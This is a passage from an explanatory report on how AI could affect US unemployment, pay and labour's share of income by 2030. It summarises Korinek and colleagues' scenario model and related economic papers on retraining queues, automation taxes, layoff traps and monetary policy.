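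The cost objection that Roosevelt's aides raised is therefore much stronger at this scale, although AI's gains might also provide much more tax revenue. The plan's value also depends on what the workers do. People paid to do paperwork that software did better would know it, and would struggle to find the dignity that Sperling wants for them. Paying them to look after old people who now get too little help would be better than sending them cheques, because the country would get care as well as employment. This limits the plan mostly to hands-on jobs, where the shortage of qualified supervisors would slow it down.

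A milder objection is that a large programme might come too early or in the wrong places. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* predicts that AI will affect jobs unevenly and recommends targeted, adaptable policies rather than sweeping ones. That suits a transition of twenty or thirty years, in which a state could add care jobs as its insurance offices shrank. In the ten-year case, waiting to see which places needed help would leave millions without work while the government set up the programmes.

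## What do models of the transition say about unemployment and pay by 2030?

The calculations so far have taken the length of a job search as given and mostly left pay aside. The two interact, because a firm that can cut pay has less reason to dismiss people. Korinek and colleagues built a model that calculates both, month by month, up to the start of 2030. Anthropic's institute published it in September 2026. As an AI developer, Anthropic has a stake in the results, though it isn't obvious which results would suit it. Eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu, Autor and Restrepo, commented on a draft. Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions, according to its web page *What will our economic future look like?*, where anyone can change the model's assumptions and see how the results change.

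The model has three scenarios, modest, substantial and extreme, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The modest scenario's output gain is slightly larger than an estimate Acemoglu published in 2025. The substantial scenario is close to what banks and consultancies were forecasting in 2023. The extreme scenario goes far beyond those and is similar to the ones in studies of artificial general intelligence, such as Korinek and Suh's.

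### What the model assumes about AI

The model uses the wide definition of white-collar work and treats all other occupations as hands-on. AI affects only white-collar tasks. Five numbers describe what it does to them:

- *m* is the share of all the economy's tasks that AI affects, measured by the pay that went to those tasks before AI.
- *d*, the diffusion share, is the fraction of the instances of those tasks that people or firms actually do with AI.
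- *a* is the gain each time they use it. It is a logarithm, so 0.45 means that a dollar buys 57 percent more of the work.
- ψ is the share of AI use in which the machine works alone instead of helping a person.
- ρ is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task automated.

In the substantial scenario, AI affects about 48 of every 100 hours of today's white-collar work by 2030, but firms use it for only 19. It does 14 of those hours alone and helps a person with the other 5. New tasks add back between 3 and 4 hours of work for people. In the extreme scenario, AI does 43 of the 100 hours alone, and no new tasks appear.

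| Assumption | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects, *m* | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion, *d* | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per use, *a* | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share automated, ψ | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task, ρ | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of changing occupation, μ | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
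| Missing hands-on jobs advertised each month | | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The starting values are partly based on data. The 14 percent is Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure, averaged over all occupations. The 10 percent is a judgement, set below the share of firms using AI because those firms use it for only some of their work. For the automation share, about half of chat use in Anthropic's records looks like automation, as does about three quarters of use through its programming interface.

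The values for 2030 are assumptions. The boldest is that diffusion in the extreme scenario rises from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years, far faster than electric motors spread through factories.

### How jobs and pay respond

Productivity here means the output that the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. To a first approximation, AI raises it by

Δ ln *TFP* ≈ *s*<sub>L</sub> × *m* × *d* × *a*

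where *TFP* is productivity, *s*<sub>L</sub> is the labour share (0.6) and Δ is the gap between the economy with AI and the same economy without it. In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent.

Workers and the owners of capital divide the gain between them. Automated office work needs chips and data centres, so AI raises the demand for capital and therefore its rental price, *r*. Whatever owners gain this way reduces the gain in the average wage, *w*:

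Δ ln *w* ≈ *mda* − (*s*<sub>K</sub>/*s*<sub>L</sub>) Δ ln *r*

Here *s*<sub>K</sub> is capital's share of income, 0.4. If the rental price didn't change, pay in the substantial scenario would rise by about 5.5 percent. In the model the rental price rises by 4.6 percent, so pay rises by only about 2 percent.

The number of people who have to change occupation depends on a different sum. If workers could move freely, employment in hands-on occupations would grow by roughly

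(1 − ρ)ψ*md* + (1 − σ)(1 − ψ)*mda*

The first part is the work that machines take over, minus the new tasks that people get. The second part is the labour that AI saves when it helps people instead of replacing them. Korinek and colleagues set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.5, so half of that saving goes to doing more of the same work. In the substantial scenario, the first part is 6.75 percent and the second is 0.7 percent. White-collar employment would have to fall by about 4.5 percent to supply the workers, a smaller percentage because white-collar workers are a larger group.

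The gain per use, *a*, hardly affects this sum because the first part doesn't contain it. As a result, so-so technologies displace nearly as many people as excellent ones.

In one model, white-collar pay moves part of the way each month towards the level at which firms would employ everyone still attached to white-collar work, including those who have lost their jobs. Korinek and colleagues assume that half the gap remains after a year. If pay needed to fall by 20 percent, it would fall by about 10 percent in the first year and another 5 in the second. Meanwhile, firms want fewer workers than they have at current pay, so they cut jobs through attrition and then layoffs.

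Displaced workers then look for jobs in both groups, but they are at a disadvantage outside their own. The effective number of people searching for hands-on jobs is

*S*<sub>N</sub> = *U*<sub>N</sub> + μ*U*<sub>C</sub>

where *U*<sub>N</sub> and *U*<sub>C</sub> are the unemployed from hands-on and white-collar occupations. A μ of 0.17 reproduces how often unemployed people switched groups in 2010–19. At that value, 100 unemployed office workers count for as much as 17 unemployed builders or care aides. In the extreme scenario they count for 4. Hands-on employers, for their part, don't advertise all their missing jobs at once. They advertise a tenth of them each month in the modest scenario and half in the extreme one, so that scenario combines the hardest crossing with the quickest recruiters.

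### The three scenarios in 2030

The table gives the results for the start of 2030. The figures for pay and GDP are differences from an economy without AI, in which pay would grow by about 1.7 percent a year.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar unemployment rate | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Total unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| White-collar pay | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
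| Pay in other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Average pay | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| GDP | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the modest scenario, AI's effect would be hard to find in national statistics. The extra output equals about ten months of ordinary growth.

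In the substantial scenario, growth reaches 5.4 percent, faster than in any year of the 1990s dot-com boom, while unemployment stays at a level most Americans would call normal. Out of every 1,000 workers, about 25 have to leave white-collar work by 2030, according to Anthropic's page. By then, 18 of them are in hands-on jobs and 7 are still looking. The bigger change is in labour's share of income, which falls by four points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

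In the extreme scenario, white-collar employment falls by 21.5 percent, or about 22 million jobs, between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. The published figures imply that about 8 million of those workers would be in hands-on jobs by then, while unemployment would be nearly 14 million higher. Fewer than two in five displaced workers would have found new work, compared with about seven in ten in the substantial scenario.

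Employers in construction and care want many more people in this scenario, but few unemployed accountants can take the jobs. Hands-on employment grows by only about 13 percent, while it would grow by more than a third if people could move freely between occupations. The unemployment rate for hands-on workers falls from 5.4 percent today to about 4 percent, and their pay rises by a third relative to the economy without AI.

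Even so, reabsorption in this scenario is fast. Moving 8 million people in three and a half years means a net flow of about 190,000 a month, roughly four times the flow through unemployment today. If hands-on employers could not expand that fast, total unemployment would be higher than 11.9 percent.

In the extreme scenario, GDP is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but total pay is only 0.5 percent higher. Almost all the extra income goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. White-collar workers together earn 31 percent less, and workers in other occupations together gain about as much as white-collar workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that returning white-collar workers' income to its level without AI would take transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, close to what Social Security and Medicare cost together, and would still leave everyone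 else more than 20 percent ahead. They note that no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

In the extreme scenario, AI takes part in about half of white-collar work and does 43 percent of it alone. White-collar employment falls by only half that percentage, because demand for the office work people still do rises as the economy grows richer, and because lower pay leads firms to keep some workers they would otherwise replace. Unemployment reaches 17.9 percent after only three and a half years, with less than half of white-collar work fully automated.

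### Lower pay or higher unemployment

The results for the extreme scenario depend heavily on how fast white-collar pay falls, one of the least certain numbers in the model. The table shows how the results change when ξ changes and the technology stays the same.

| Extreme scenario, 2030 | Fully flexible pay (ξ = 0) | Baseline (ξ = 0.5) | Rigid (ξ = 0.75) | Very rigid (ξ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
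| White-collar pay | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| White-collar unemployment rate | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Total unemployment rate | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| White-collar employment since mid-2026 | −1.3% | −21.5% | −25.9% | −28.5% |
| Pay in other occupations | +70.1% | +33.6% | +25.8% | +21.1% |

If pay adjusts at once, unemployment ends up lower than it is today, but office workers who would have earned $80,000 earn about $46,000. Nearly all of them still have office jobs, so the unemployment rate would not reflect their lost pay. If pay hardly adjusts, almost a quarter of the white-collar labour force is out of work, and those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI.

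White-collar workers as a group lose more when pay is flexible. The figures in the table imply that their combined pay would be more than 40 percent lower with fully flexible pay, and a little over a quarter lower with very rigid pay. This is because σ is 0.5, so a 10 percent pay cut leads firms to employ only about 5 percent more people. The smaller loss under rigid pay falls on those who lose their jobs instead of being spread over everyone.

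The fully flexible case probably exaggerates how many people would stay in office work. White-collar pay there is only about a third of hands-on pay, although the two start out equal in the model. With a gap that large, many office workers would surely leave without waiting for a layoff. In the model they don't, because the quit rate depends on how easy it is to find a job, not on what the other job pays, and anyone who changes group must first become unemployed. As a result, falling pay keeps people in office work, and only layoffs push them out.

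It is hard to say which column is most realistic. Firms usually change base pay about once a year and rarely cut it in dollar terms, and if pay falls only through inflation, closing a large gap can take a decade. That evidence suggests a ξ near 0.9. Pay for new hires is much more flexible, however, and displaced workers who find new jobs typically take pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent. Korinek and colleagues settle on 0.5 because they expect pay to become less rigid when a shock is large, visible and permanent. They note that pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, and that inflation lowered real pay by several percent in 2021–23.

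This is a reasonable choice, but 2009 and 2020 were emergencies in which managers could ask staff to accept cuts. A profitable insurer that is replacing claims staff with software has a weaker case for cutting the pay of those who remain. If the true value is closer to 0.9, total unemployment reaches about 15 percent in the extreme scenario. In the substantial scenario, the same change raises it only from 4.6 to 5.2 percent.

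### When capital is scarce

Average pay rises in all three scenarios, but that result depends on how easily the economy can add machines. Korinek and colleagues measure this with an elasticity, ε, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when its rental price rises by 1 percent. They set ε to 3. If ε is infinite, investors supply any amount of capital at the same price.

| Average pay in 2030, compared with no AI | ε = 1 | ε = 3 (baseline) | ε = 6 | Unlimited capital |
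|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial scenario | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Extreme scenario | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |

With an ε of 1, the average worker is worse off than without AI, and in the extreme scenario pay falls below today's level. The cause is a shortage of capital, which Allen also blamed for Britain's slow wage growth before 1840. The labour share falls in every version, and in the extreme scenario it falls to 49 percent even when capital is unlimited.

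Three is a fairly generous value. It is half the long-run estimate of about 6 by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, who thought their own figure conservative because much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply of capital. It is also higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. Korinek and colleagues defend it by arguing that automating office work mostly requires computing equipment, which companies can finance anywhere in the world and build in a year or two. That is plausible for data centres as long as power and chips are available, but less plausible for the vans, tools and buildings that millions of new hands-on workers would need.

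The worst case for workers combines scarce capital with mediocre technology. Korinek and colleagues model a version in which AI is as widespread and productive as in the substantial scenario, but 90 percent of its use is automation, no new tasks appear and ε is 1. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, yet total pay is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Restoring white-collar workers' income would take 84 percent of the gain, compared with about a third in the extreme scenario. The country could therefore grow less than in the extreme scenario and find it much harder to compensate workers who lose income.

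### What Americans expect

Respondents to the August 2026 survey of 10,980 US adults, the source of the eight-month job search used earlier, also answered four other questions. They gave a date by which AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-worthy discovery. They also estimated how much of AI's capability people would use and how much time it saves, and said whether it would work alone.

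Opinions differed widely. Fifty-two percent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees. Thirty-nine percent expected the Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent said it would never happen. About 30 percent thought AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent thought it at least halves the time.

Korinek and colleagues then ran the model separately on each set of answers from the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The median result is close to the substantial scenario.

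| Result for 2030 | Median | Middle half of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar employment since mid-2026 | −4.2% | −9% to −1% |
| White-collar unemployment rate | 4.6% | 3% to 8% |
| Total unemployment rate | 4.6% | 4% to 6% |
| White-collar pay, compared with no AI | +0.6% | −2% to +7% |

The respondents answered questions about technology and didn't forecast any of these outcomes themselves. The model converted their answers into unemployment rates, using the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey left out. According to Anthropic, about one in ten respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

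The match with the substantial scenario also depends on which survey answer is used to measure AI's abilities. The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues convert to 71 percent of white-collar work. But when white-collar workers estimated the share of their own working time that would go to tasks AI could do about as well as they can, the median answer was 27 percent. Using that figure would put *m* at about 0.17, below even the modest scenario. People evidently expect AI to do more of other people's work than of their own, and the survey is better evidence of those beliefs than of what will happen to employment.

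### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out recessions, financial crises, policy responses and the fall in spending when people lose their jobs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, emphasises the last of these omissions. The model also assumes that robotics doesn't advance quickly, which is the main reason the scenarios stop in 2030. Most of these simplifications make the scenarios look milder than they should, but the model also ignores the extra demand from building data centres, which makes them look harsher.

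The model treats workers coarsely, as some of the reviewers pointed out. Everyone within a group earns the same, so a call-centre agent and a surgeon take the same pay cut. A displaced worker who moves into hands-on work earns the going wage immediately. In the extreme scenario, a former accountant would therefore start as an electrician on full pay, after that pay had risen by a third. Studies of real displaced workers find large and lasting earnings losses, especially among those who change occupation. The model's average pay figures are therefore probably too high, even if its unemployment figures are right.

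Nobody in the model retires or stops looking for work in response to AI. New entrants join the two groups in proportion to their existing size, so young people keep entering white-collar work as its jobs decline, unlike in past shifts out of farming and factory work. If new entrants moved away from white-collar work, unemployment would probably be lower in the substantial scenario, where retirements could cover the whole fall in white-collar jobs. If a third of the additional unemployed in the extreme scenario stopped searching, the official unemployment rate would be about 9.5 percent instead of 11.9, but just as many people would be out of work.

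Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. The model can't settle that question because it sets σ at 0.5 and allows no more than one new task for each automated one. Under those assumptions, workers always move out of white-collar jobs, whatever the other values are. Growth would require demand for office work to be elastic, as demand for cotton cloth was in the nineteenth century. Published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1, but the paper's robustness tests vary only the supply of capital and the rigidity of pay, not σ.

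According to Anthropic, some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the extreme scenario, AI adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues agree that this figure is probably a lower bound.

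Ben Moll, one of the reviewers, has bet against growth as fast as in the extreme scenario. He and the economist Alex Imas dismissed forecasts that people would be ten times richer in 15 years, which would take growth of 16.6 percent a year. The extreme scenario reaches that rate in its last year, though the paper reports it as 15.4 percent because it measures growth in logarithms. Moll argues that such growth would require, among other things, automation to spread far faster than it ever has and people to keep buying more of whatever AI made cheap.

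Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of the bet. Moll put up $40,000 in August 2026, and loses if real US GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. His side staked $240,000 against $60,000, so his opponents would gain on average if the chance of such a year is above 20 percent. If the extreme scenario came true, he would lose by the start of 2030.

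Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities and use are growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. Growth in abilities and use is a better early indicator than unemployment, because unemployment barely differs between the scenarios before 2028 and could also rise in an ordinary recession.

### Independent estimates

Acemoglu, another of the reviewers, expects AI to cause some net job losses within five years, but says in a Goldman Sachs podcast that they will be less than 2 to 4 percent. By comparison, total employment in the model is about 1 percent lower than without AI in the substantial scenario and more than 8 percent lower in the extreme one. Acemoglu's main reason for expecting limited losses is that companies still lack reliable, easy-to-use products built on AI models, outside a few fields such as programming.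 He expects larger losses over 10 to 15 years if investment continues to favour replacing workers, and calls the combination of AI with robotics the biggest unknown.

Goldman Sachs' economists start from past productivity gains instead of from tasks. They expect AI to raise labour productivity by 15 percent once firms have fully adopted it, and they estimate job losses from how such gains have affected jobs in the past. According to the Miami Herald, their rule is that every 1 percent of productivity growth driven by technology adds about half a percentage point to job destruction over two years. In January 2026 they estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs (Fortune, 2026). By July their estimate was 9 percent, or 15 million workers over ten years. The productivity forecast was 15 percent both times, so the increase must come from a stronger assumed link between productivity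 and job losses. The estimate changed this much in six months, so it is rough.

Fifteen million people over ten years is 1.5 million a year, slightly more than the roughly 1.1 million white-collar jobs that disappear each year in the substantial scenario and about a quarter of the number in the extreme one. The two approaches also give similar results for unemployment. Goldman expects AI to raise the rate by less than one percentage point in any year, and 1.5 million displaced workers a year would add about 0.6 points if their job searches lasted eight months.

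Briggs, the Goldman economist, also expects job creation to make up for all the losses in the long run. American employers create about 30 million jobs a year and destroy about 29 million, so a 5 percent increase in job creation would supply the 15 million jobs needed over a decade. This assumes AI doesn't lower the usual rate of job creation in offices, where many new jobs now appear.

In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), Briggs warns that the effects would be much larger if job losses came early. If the same 15 million people lost their jobs over three years instead of ten, and still took eight months to find new work, unemployment would rise by about 2 percentage points instead of 0.6.

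## Can firms automate faster than the economy can adjust?

Unemployment rises higher when the same number of jobs disappear over a shorter period, but only until the displaced workers find new jobs. Some economists think fast automation could do more lasting harm, because people who face long waits for retraining may give up on work for good, and employers who all cut their wage bills at once may lose customers.

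### A queue for retraining

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, Inter-American Development Bank, April 2026) compares two model economies that eventually automate the same 35 percent of work, one slowly and one fast. Everyone starts with a job. People who lose theirs to machines join a queue for retraining, and each year about a fifth of the queue finishes and moves to work that machines can't do. Others give up and leave the labour force permanently.

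In the model, automation spreads along an S-shaped curve whose steepness, κ, is the speed of adoption. Displacement peaks at the curve's midpoint, at a yearly rate of κ × 0.35/4 of the workforce, so doubling κ doubles the peak. The table shows the two cases, with the first three rows calculated from the model's formulas and results.

| | Slow (κ = 0.15) | Fast (κ = 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for automation to go from 10% to 90% complete | 29 years | 4 years |
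| Workforce displaced in the worst year | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| Displaced workers who give up for good | about a fifth | about two-fifths |
| Labour force participation at the end (100% at the start) | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| Pay in the remaining work, compared with the start | −20% | −15% |

For the first 33 years, pay in the remaining work is lower with fast adoption than with slower adoption. After that it is higher, because fewer people completed their retraining and competed for those jobs. Average pay could therefore eventually make the faster transition look better for workers.

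People in the model are more likely to give up when new arrivals outnumber those finishing training, and when pay in the work they are training for falls. The result depends entirely on this behaviour. A fixed share of the queue finishes each year, so a longer queue produces more graduates, unlike at a college with a fixed number of places. If people gave up at a constant rate of, say, 5 percent a year, a fifth of them would leave for good whether displacement took four years or forty.

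The evidence for that behaviour is partial. Levy Yeyati set the response to pay to match the change in labour force participation in American areas exposed to Chinese imports, but leaves the response to crowding for later empirical work. The assumption that nobody returns is too strong for the United States, where millions of people move from outside the labour force into a job every month, though it is more plausible for people in their late fifties. The assumption that a fifth of people finish retraining each year is at the slow end of the range Levy Yeyati considers realistic. It implies an average wait of five years, far longer than a nursing course for people who already have a degree.

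Levy Yeyati then calculates the speed of automation that would most benefit society, weighing the added output against the harm from unemployment and permanent exit from the workforce. That speed is a κ of 0.36, at which automation takes about twelve years to go from 10 to 90 percent complete. Even then, about 11 percent of the workforce leaves for good. Firms left to themselves would automate faster, because each ignores the crowding it causes for other firms' former workers. In the paper's illustration, they choose a κ of 0.90, which takes about five years.

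The 0.90 is an illustrative figure. The paper's range for actual adoption, based on surveys of AI use, is 0.3 to 0.6, which includes the best speed. The best speed also depends on treating a year of permanent exit from the workforce as five times as harmful as a year of unemployment. Workers' total income over the century differs by only 0.7 percent between the slow and fast cases, so the argument for slowing down is mostly about people who would permanently stop working.

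Better retraining raises the best speed of automation in this model, so a government that wants fast automation should build training capacity before displacement peaks. Employers that retrain their own staff also help, because those workers never join the public queue. However, UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The push to reskill workers displaced by AI could backfire* reports that more capacity does not always help. The business school professor Emadi finds that it can speed up automation further if few people still do the work by hand and a small rise in labour costs is enough to make firms automate sooner. Otherwise, extra capacity works as intended.

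### Savings, time and a temporary tax

Fast automation can also hurt displaced workers who keep looking for work. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) study people who will eventually find new work but can't borrow much until then. A claims adjuster who will earn $50,000 again in three years can't use that future salary to pay this year's rent. A dollar now is therefore worth more to her, relative to a dollar later, than the market interest rate implies, but her employer uses the market rate when deciding when to automate. As a result, firms automate too early, even by the standard of a government with no wish to redistribute income.

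In the quantitative version of their model, firms automate considerably faster than is optimal, and slowing to the optimal speed raises welfare by 4 percent. The gain remains important even with generous social insurance. This mechanism needs weaker assumptions than Levy Yeyati's, since many people clearly have trouble borrowing after losing a job. It applies less to people with large savings.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, estimate how large a tax would slow automation by the right amount. Displaced workers' incomes fall most in the early years, before they have had time to change jobs, so spreading out the shock reduces the harm. After fitting their model to the measured losses from Chinese imports and from the automation of routine jobs, they recommend taxes of 5 to 10 percent on automation technology and trade, phased out over time. Their formulas allow for protected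 workers making less effort to change jobs. The same method favours a more gradual opening to trade than the one Colombia carried out in 1990.

A tax of that size would do little to slow AI that is far cheaper than people. In the earlier example, it would raise the price of a contract review by software from $2 to $2.20, while a lawyer's review costs $30. It would delay automation only in tasks where AI is slightly cheaper than people. Automating those tasks displaces people for little gain in output, so the economy would lose least from delaying it.

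*Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, gives a less worrying forecast. They simulate 20 years in which the cost of adopting AI falls by 90 percent and workers' exposure to it rises ninefold. Long-run unemployment stays below 6.5 percent because workers retrain and remain useful in production and in generating data for AI. This result depends on their estimate that AI and labour are strong complements. If software could do white-collar work without people, their reason for expecting low unemployment would not apply to that work.

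Evidence on how quickly people move into new work supports a slower pace of adjustment. *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations* finds that young people did most of the moving when innovations favoured cognitive work. Such transitions take generations, so forecasts based on the first few years underestimate the eventual gains. A person displaced at 55 would stop working before most of those gains arrived.

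### How one firm's savings become other firms' lost sales

The demand argument became prominent in February 2026, when Citrini Research imagined mass white-collar layoffs causing a financial crisis by 2028, and share prices fell. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) described the underlying worry that, because one person's spending is another person's income, a shift of income from workers to owners could leave firms short of customers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain why employers wouldn't hold back from automating even if they could see this coming.

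Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does. Workers spend half their income on the products of seven competing firms, and people who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their old pay through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task then cuts workers' income by $70 and the seven firms' combined sales by $35. The firm that automates saves $70 and loses only $5 in sales, while its rivals lose the other $30.

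If the cost of setting up the software rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest, each firm automates the 65 percent of its tasks that cost less than $65 to set up. The seven firms together would earn most by stopping at 35 percent. Every firm can know this and still automate more, because if it held back alone, it would lose the savings while its rivals' layoffs still reduced its sales. More competitors make the problem worse because each bears a smaller part of the loss, whereas a monopolist would bear all of it and stop at the most profitable point.

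Whether firms automate too much depends on what displaced workers go on to earn, counting benefits and time without work:

- If their income is lower than before, firms automate too much.
- If it is the same, firms automate the right amount.
- If it is higher, firms automate too little, because each one gets only part of the extra sales that better-paid workers bring.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think the first case is the normal one, because displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting losses of earnings. If displaced workers lost 25 percent of their income, as the Pennsylvania workers did in the long run, each of the seven firms would automate 68 percent of its tasks, when the best level would be 58 percent. But someone who searches for eight months and then earns 25 percent less receives only a quarter of their old pay in the first year, before benefits. With a loss that large,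 the best level falls to about 33 percent. The model covers a single period, so speed enters it only through the size of these losses, which grow when faster layoffs leave more people still searching for work.

The model's remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that other firms lose. In the example, the tax is $30, which doubles the cost of using AI and is far above the 5 to 10 percent that Lehr and Restrepo suggest. A universal basic income would raise everyone's spending but wouldn't change any firm's incentive to automate the next task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a tax in one country could push the work abroad.

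Few workers, however, spend half their income on their own industry's products. An insurer's staff spend only a small part of their pay on insurance. The example is realistic only if the seven firms represent most of the economy, but then they would also receive owners' spending and investment. The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the firms' products.

### When firms automate because others do

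*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a different trap, in which a firm would prefer to keep its staff if other firms did the same. Firms pay for AI only when they use it, but they have to pay a team whether customers come or not. In the model, a human team earns more from each customer, so it is worth having only in a large market.

Suppose a design studio has a payroll of $1 million and potential demand of $2.61 million, matching the ratio of receipts to payroll in American professional services. With its full staff, the studio brings in 15 cents more per dollar of demand than it would with AI and a smaller team, or about $392,000 in total. If AI could replace 37.5 percent of the payroll, automating would save $375,000, so the studio does slightly better by keeping everyone. But if all the other firms in town automate, local demand falls by 61 cents for every dollar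 of lost wages. The advantage of a full team then falls to about $357,000, less than the saving, so the studio does better by automating too.

With these values, firms could end up either keeping their staff or automating only if AI can replace between 35.9 and 39.2 percent of a team. Below that range they keep their staff, and above it they automate, regardless of what other firms do. When wages fall as jobs disappear, keeping staff becomes cheaper and the range shrinks, to 1.2 percentage points in one version. The 15 cents is an assumption, and other plausible values move the range to around 19 percent or to 55–63 percent, but it stays under eight points wide. In most cases, therefore, AI's abilities determine whether firms automate. Expectations alone could start a wave of layoffs only if those abilities fell within this narrow range.

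Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, asks whether layoffs could keep causing more layoffs without limit. Weak sales reduce profits, so firms automate faster, which weakens sales further. Chen distinguishes three cases: new tasks outpace automation, labour's share of income falls and then settles, or labour's share collapses. A collapse requires AI to improve faster than a threshold that rises with the creation of new tasks.

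Chen calls this a stress test, not a forecast. The threshold is doubtful because, in the main text's stability formula, a stronger response of automation to AI's progress makes the labour share more stable, the opposite of the stated result. The paper is more useful on who does the spending. The top fifth of American earners account for an estimated 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending, and many of them are white-collar workers. If those workers lost their jobs, sales would fall more than if the same number of average workers lost theirs.

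### Do owners replace the lost spending?

In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht rejects the demand argument, pointing out that every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone. If labour's share of income fell from 56 to 46 percent, the difference would go to owners. They would spend some of it and save the rest, and those savings would finance investment such as data centres.

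Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test part of this reply by letting owners buy the firms' products. In the version of their model without set-up costs, automation stops reducing total sales if owners spend enough of the savings from it. In the seven-firm example, they must spend half of the savings, or about 18 percent if displaced workers lose only 25 percent of their pay. With set-up costs, firms still automate more than would maximise their joint profits, but that is a less serious problem than a collapse in sales.

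The accounting identity can't settle the question, because it also holds in a recession. If owners want to save more than firms want to invest, output and everyone's income fall until saving and investment match. The outcome depends on how much owners spend and whether businesses want to invest the rest, which so far they do. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, identifies two ways AI adds to US demand. Rising share prices make households feel richer and spend more, and companies are investing heavily in buildings and equipment. Both depend on expected profits, so they could reverse just when layoffs began to reduce sales.

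### Do falling prices solve the problem?

Albrecht also replies that prices act as a brake, because cheaper services leave customers with more to spend (the productivity effect in the task model). The basic version of *The AI Layoff Trap* already has such a brake, because its seven firms always sell the same quantity and weaker demand only lowers the price. In the model, money income therefore falls but output does not. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates what buyers gain when AI makes goods cheaper, so the claim that both workers and owners end up worse off should be read with caution.

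Falling wages are a less attractive way to slow automation. They reduce what firms save by automating, but they also leave workers who keep their jobs with less to spend. Debts don't fall with pay. American households owe about $13 trillion on their mortgages, and Chen notes that lenders priced those loans assuming white-collar incomes would stay stable.

### Can central banks prevent a slump?

Central banks normally respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates, which encourages people to borrow and firms to invest. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) test whether this would work in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while the richest tenth of households own the capital and save much of their income. AI raises potential output by 10 percent and lowers labour's share of income from 60 to 57 percent.

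If the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was, the economy shrinks. Owners' total income stays the same in the long run, and since their share of output has risen from 40 to 43 percent, output must fall to 40/43 of its old level, a drop of 7 percent. Firms don't invest more, because weak sales offset the incentive to invest that the new technology creates. If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom, and output eventually rises by the full 10 percent. Workers' consumption falls at first, then rises above its starting level.

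Under the same formula, the fall in labour's share from 60 to about 45 percent in the extreme 2030 scenario would cut output by 27 percent if interest rates never moved. Central banks would respond, but the figure suggests how much monetary policy would have to offset in a very fast transition. The published 2030 scenarios leave out this effect.

Fornaro and Wolf see two limits to what rate cuts can do. First, the central bank would have to tolerate inflation in the early years, whereas Albrecht's argument would suggest falling prices. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real pay, and because employers rarely cut pay in dollars, prices have to rise instead. Second, interest rates can't go far below zero. Heavy investment at first raises the rate needed for full employment, but weak consumption later lowers it. In their numerical example, that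 rate stays well above zero, but a larger shift of income to owners or a lower starting rate could bring it close to zero.

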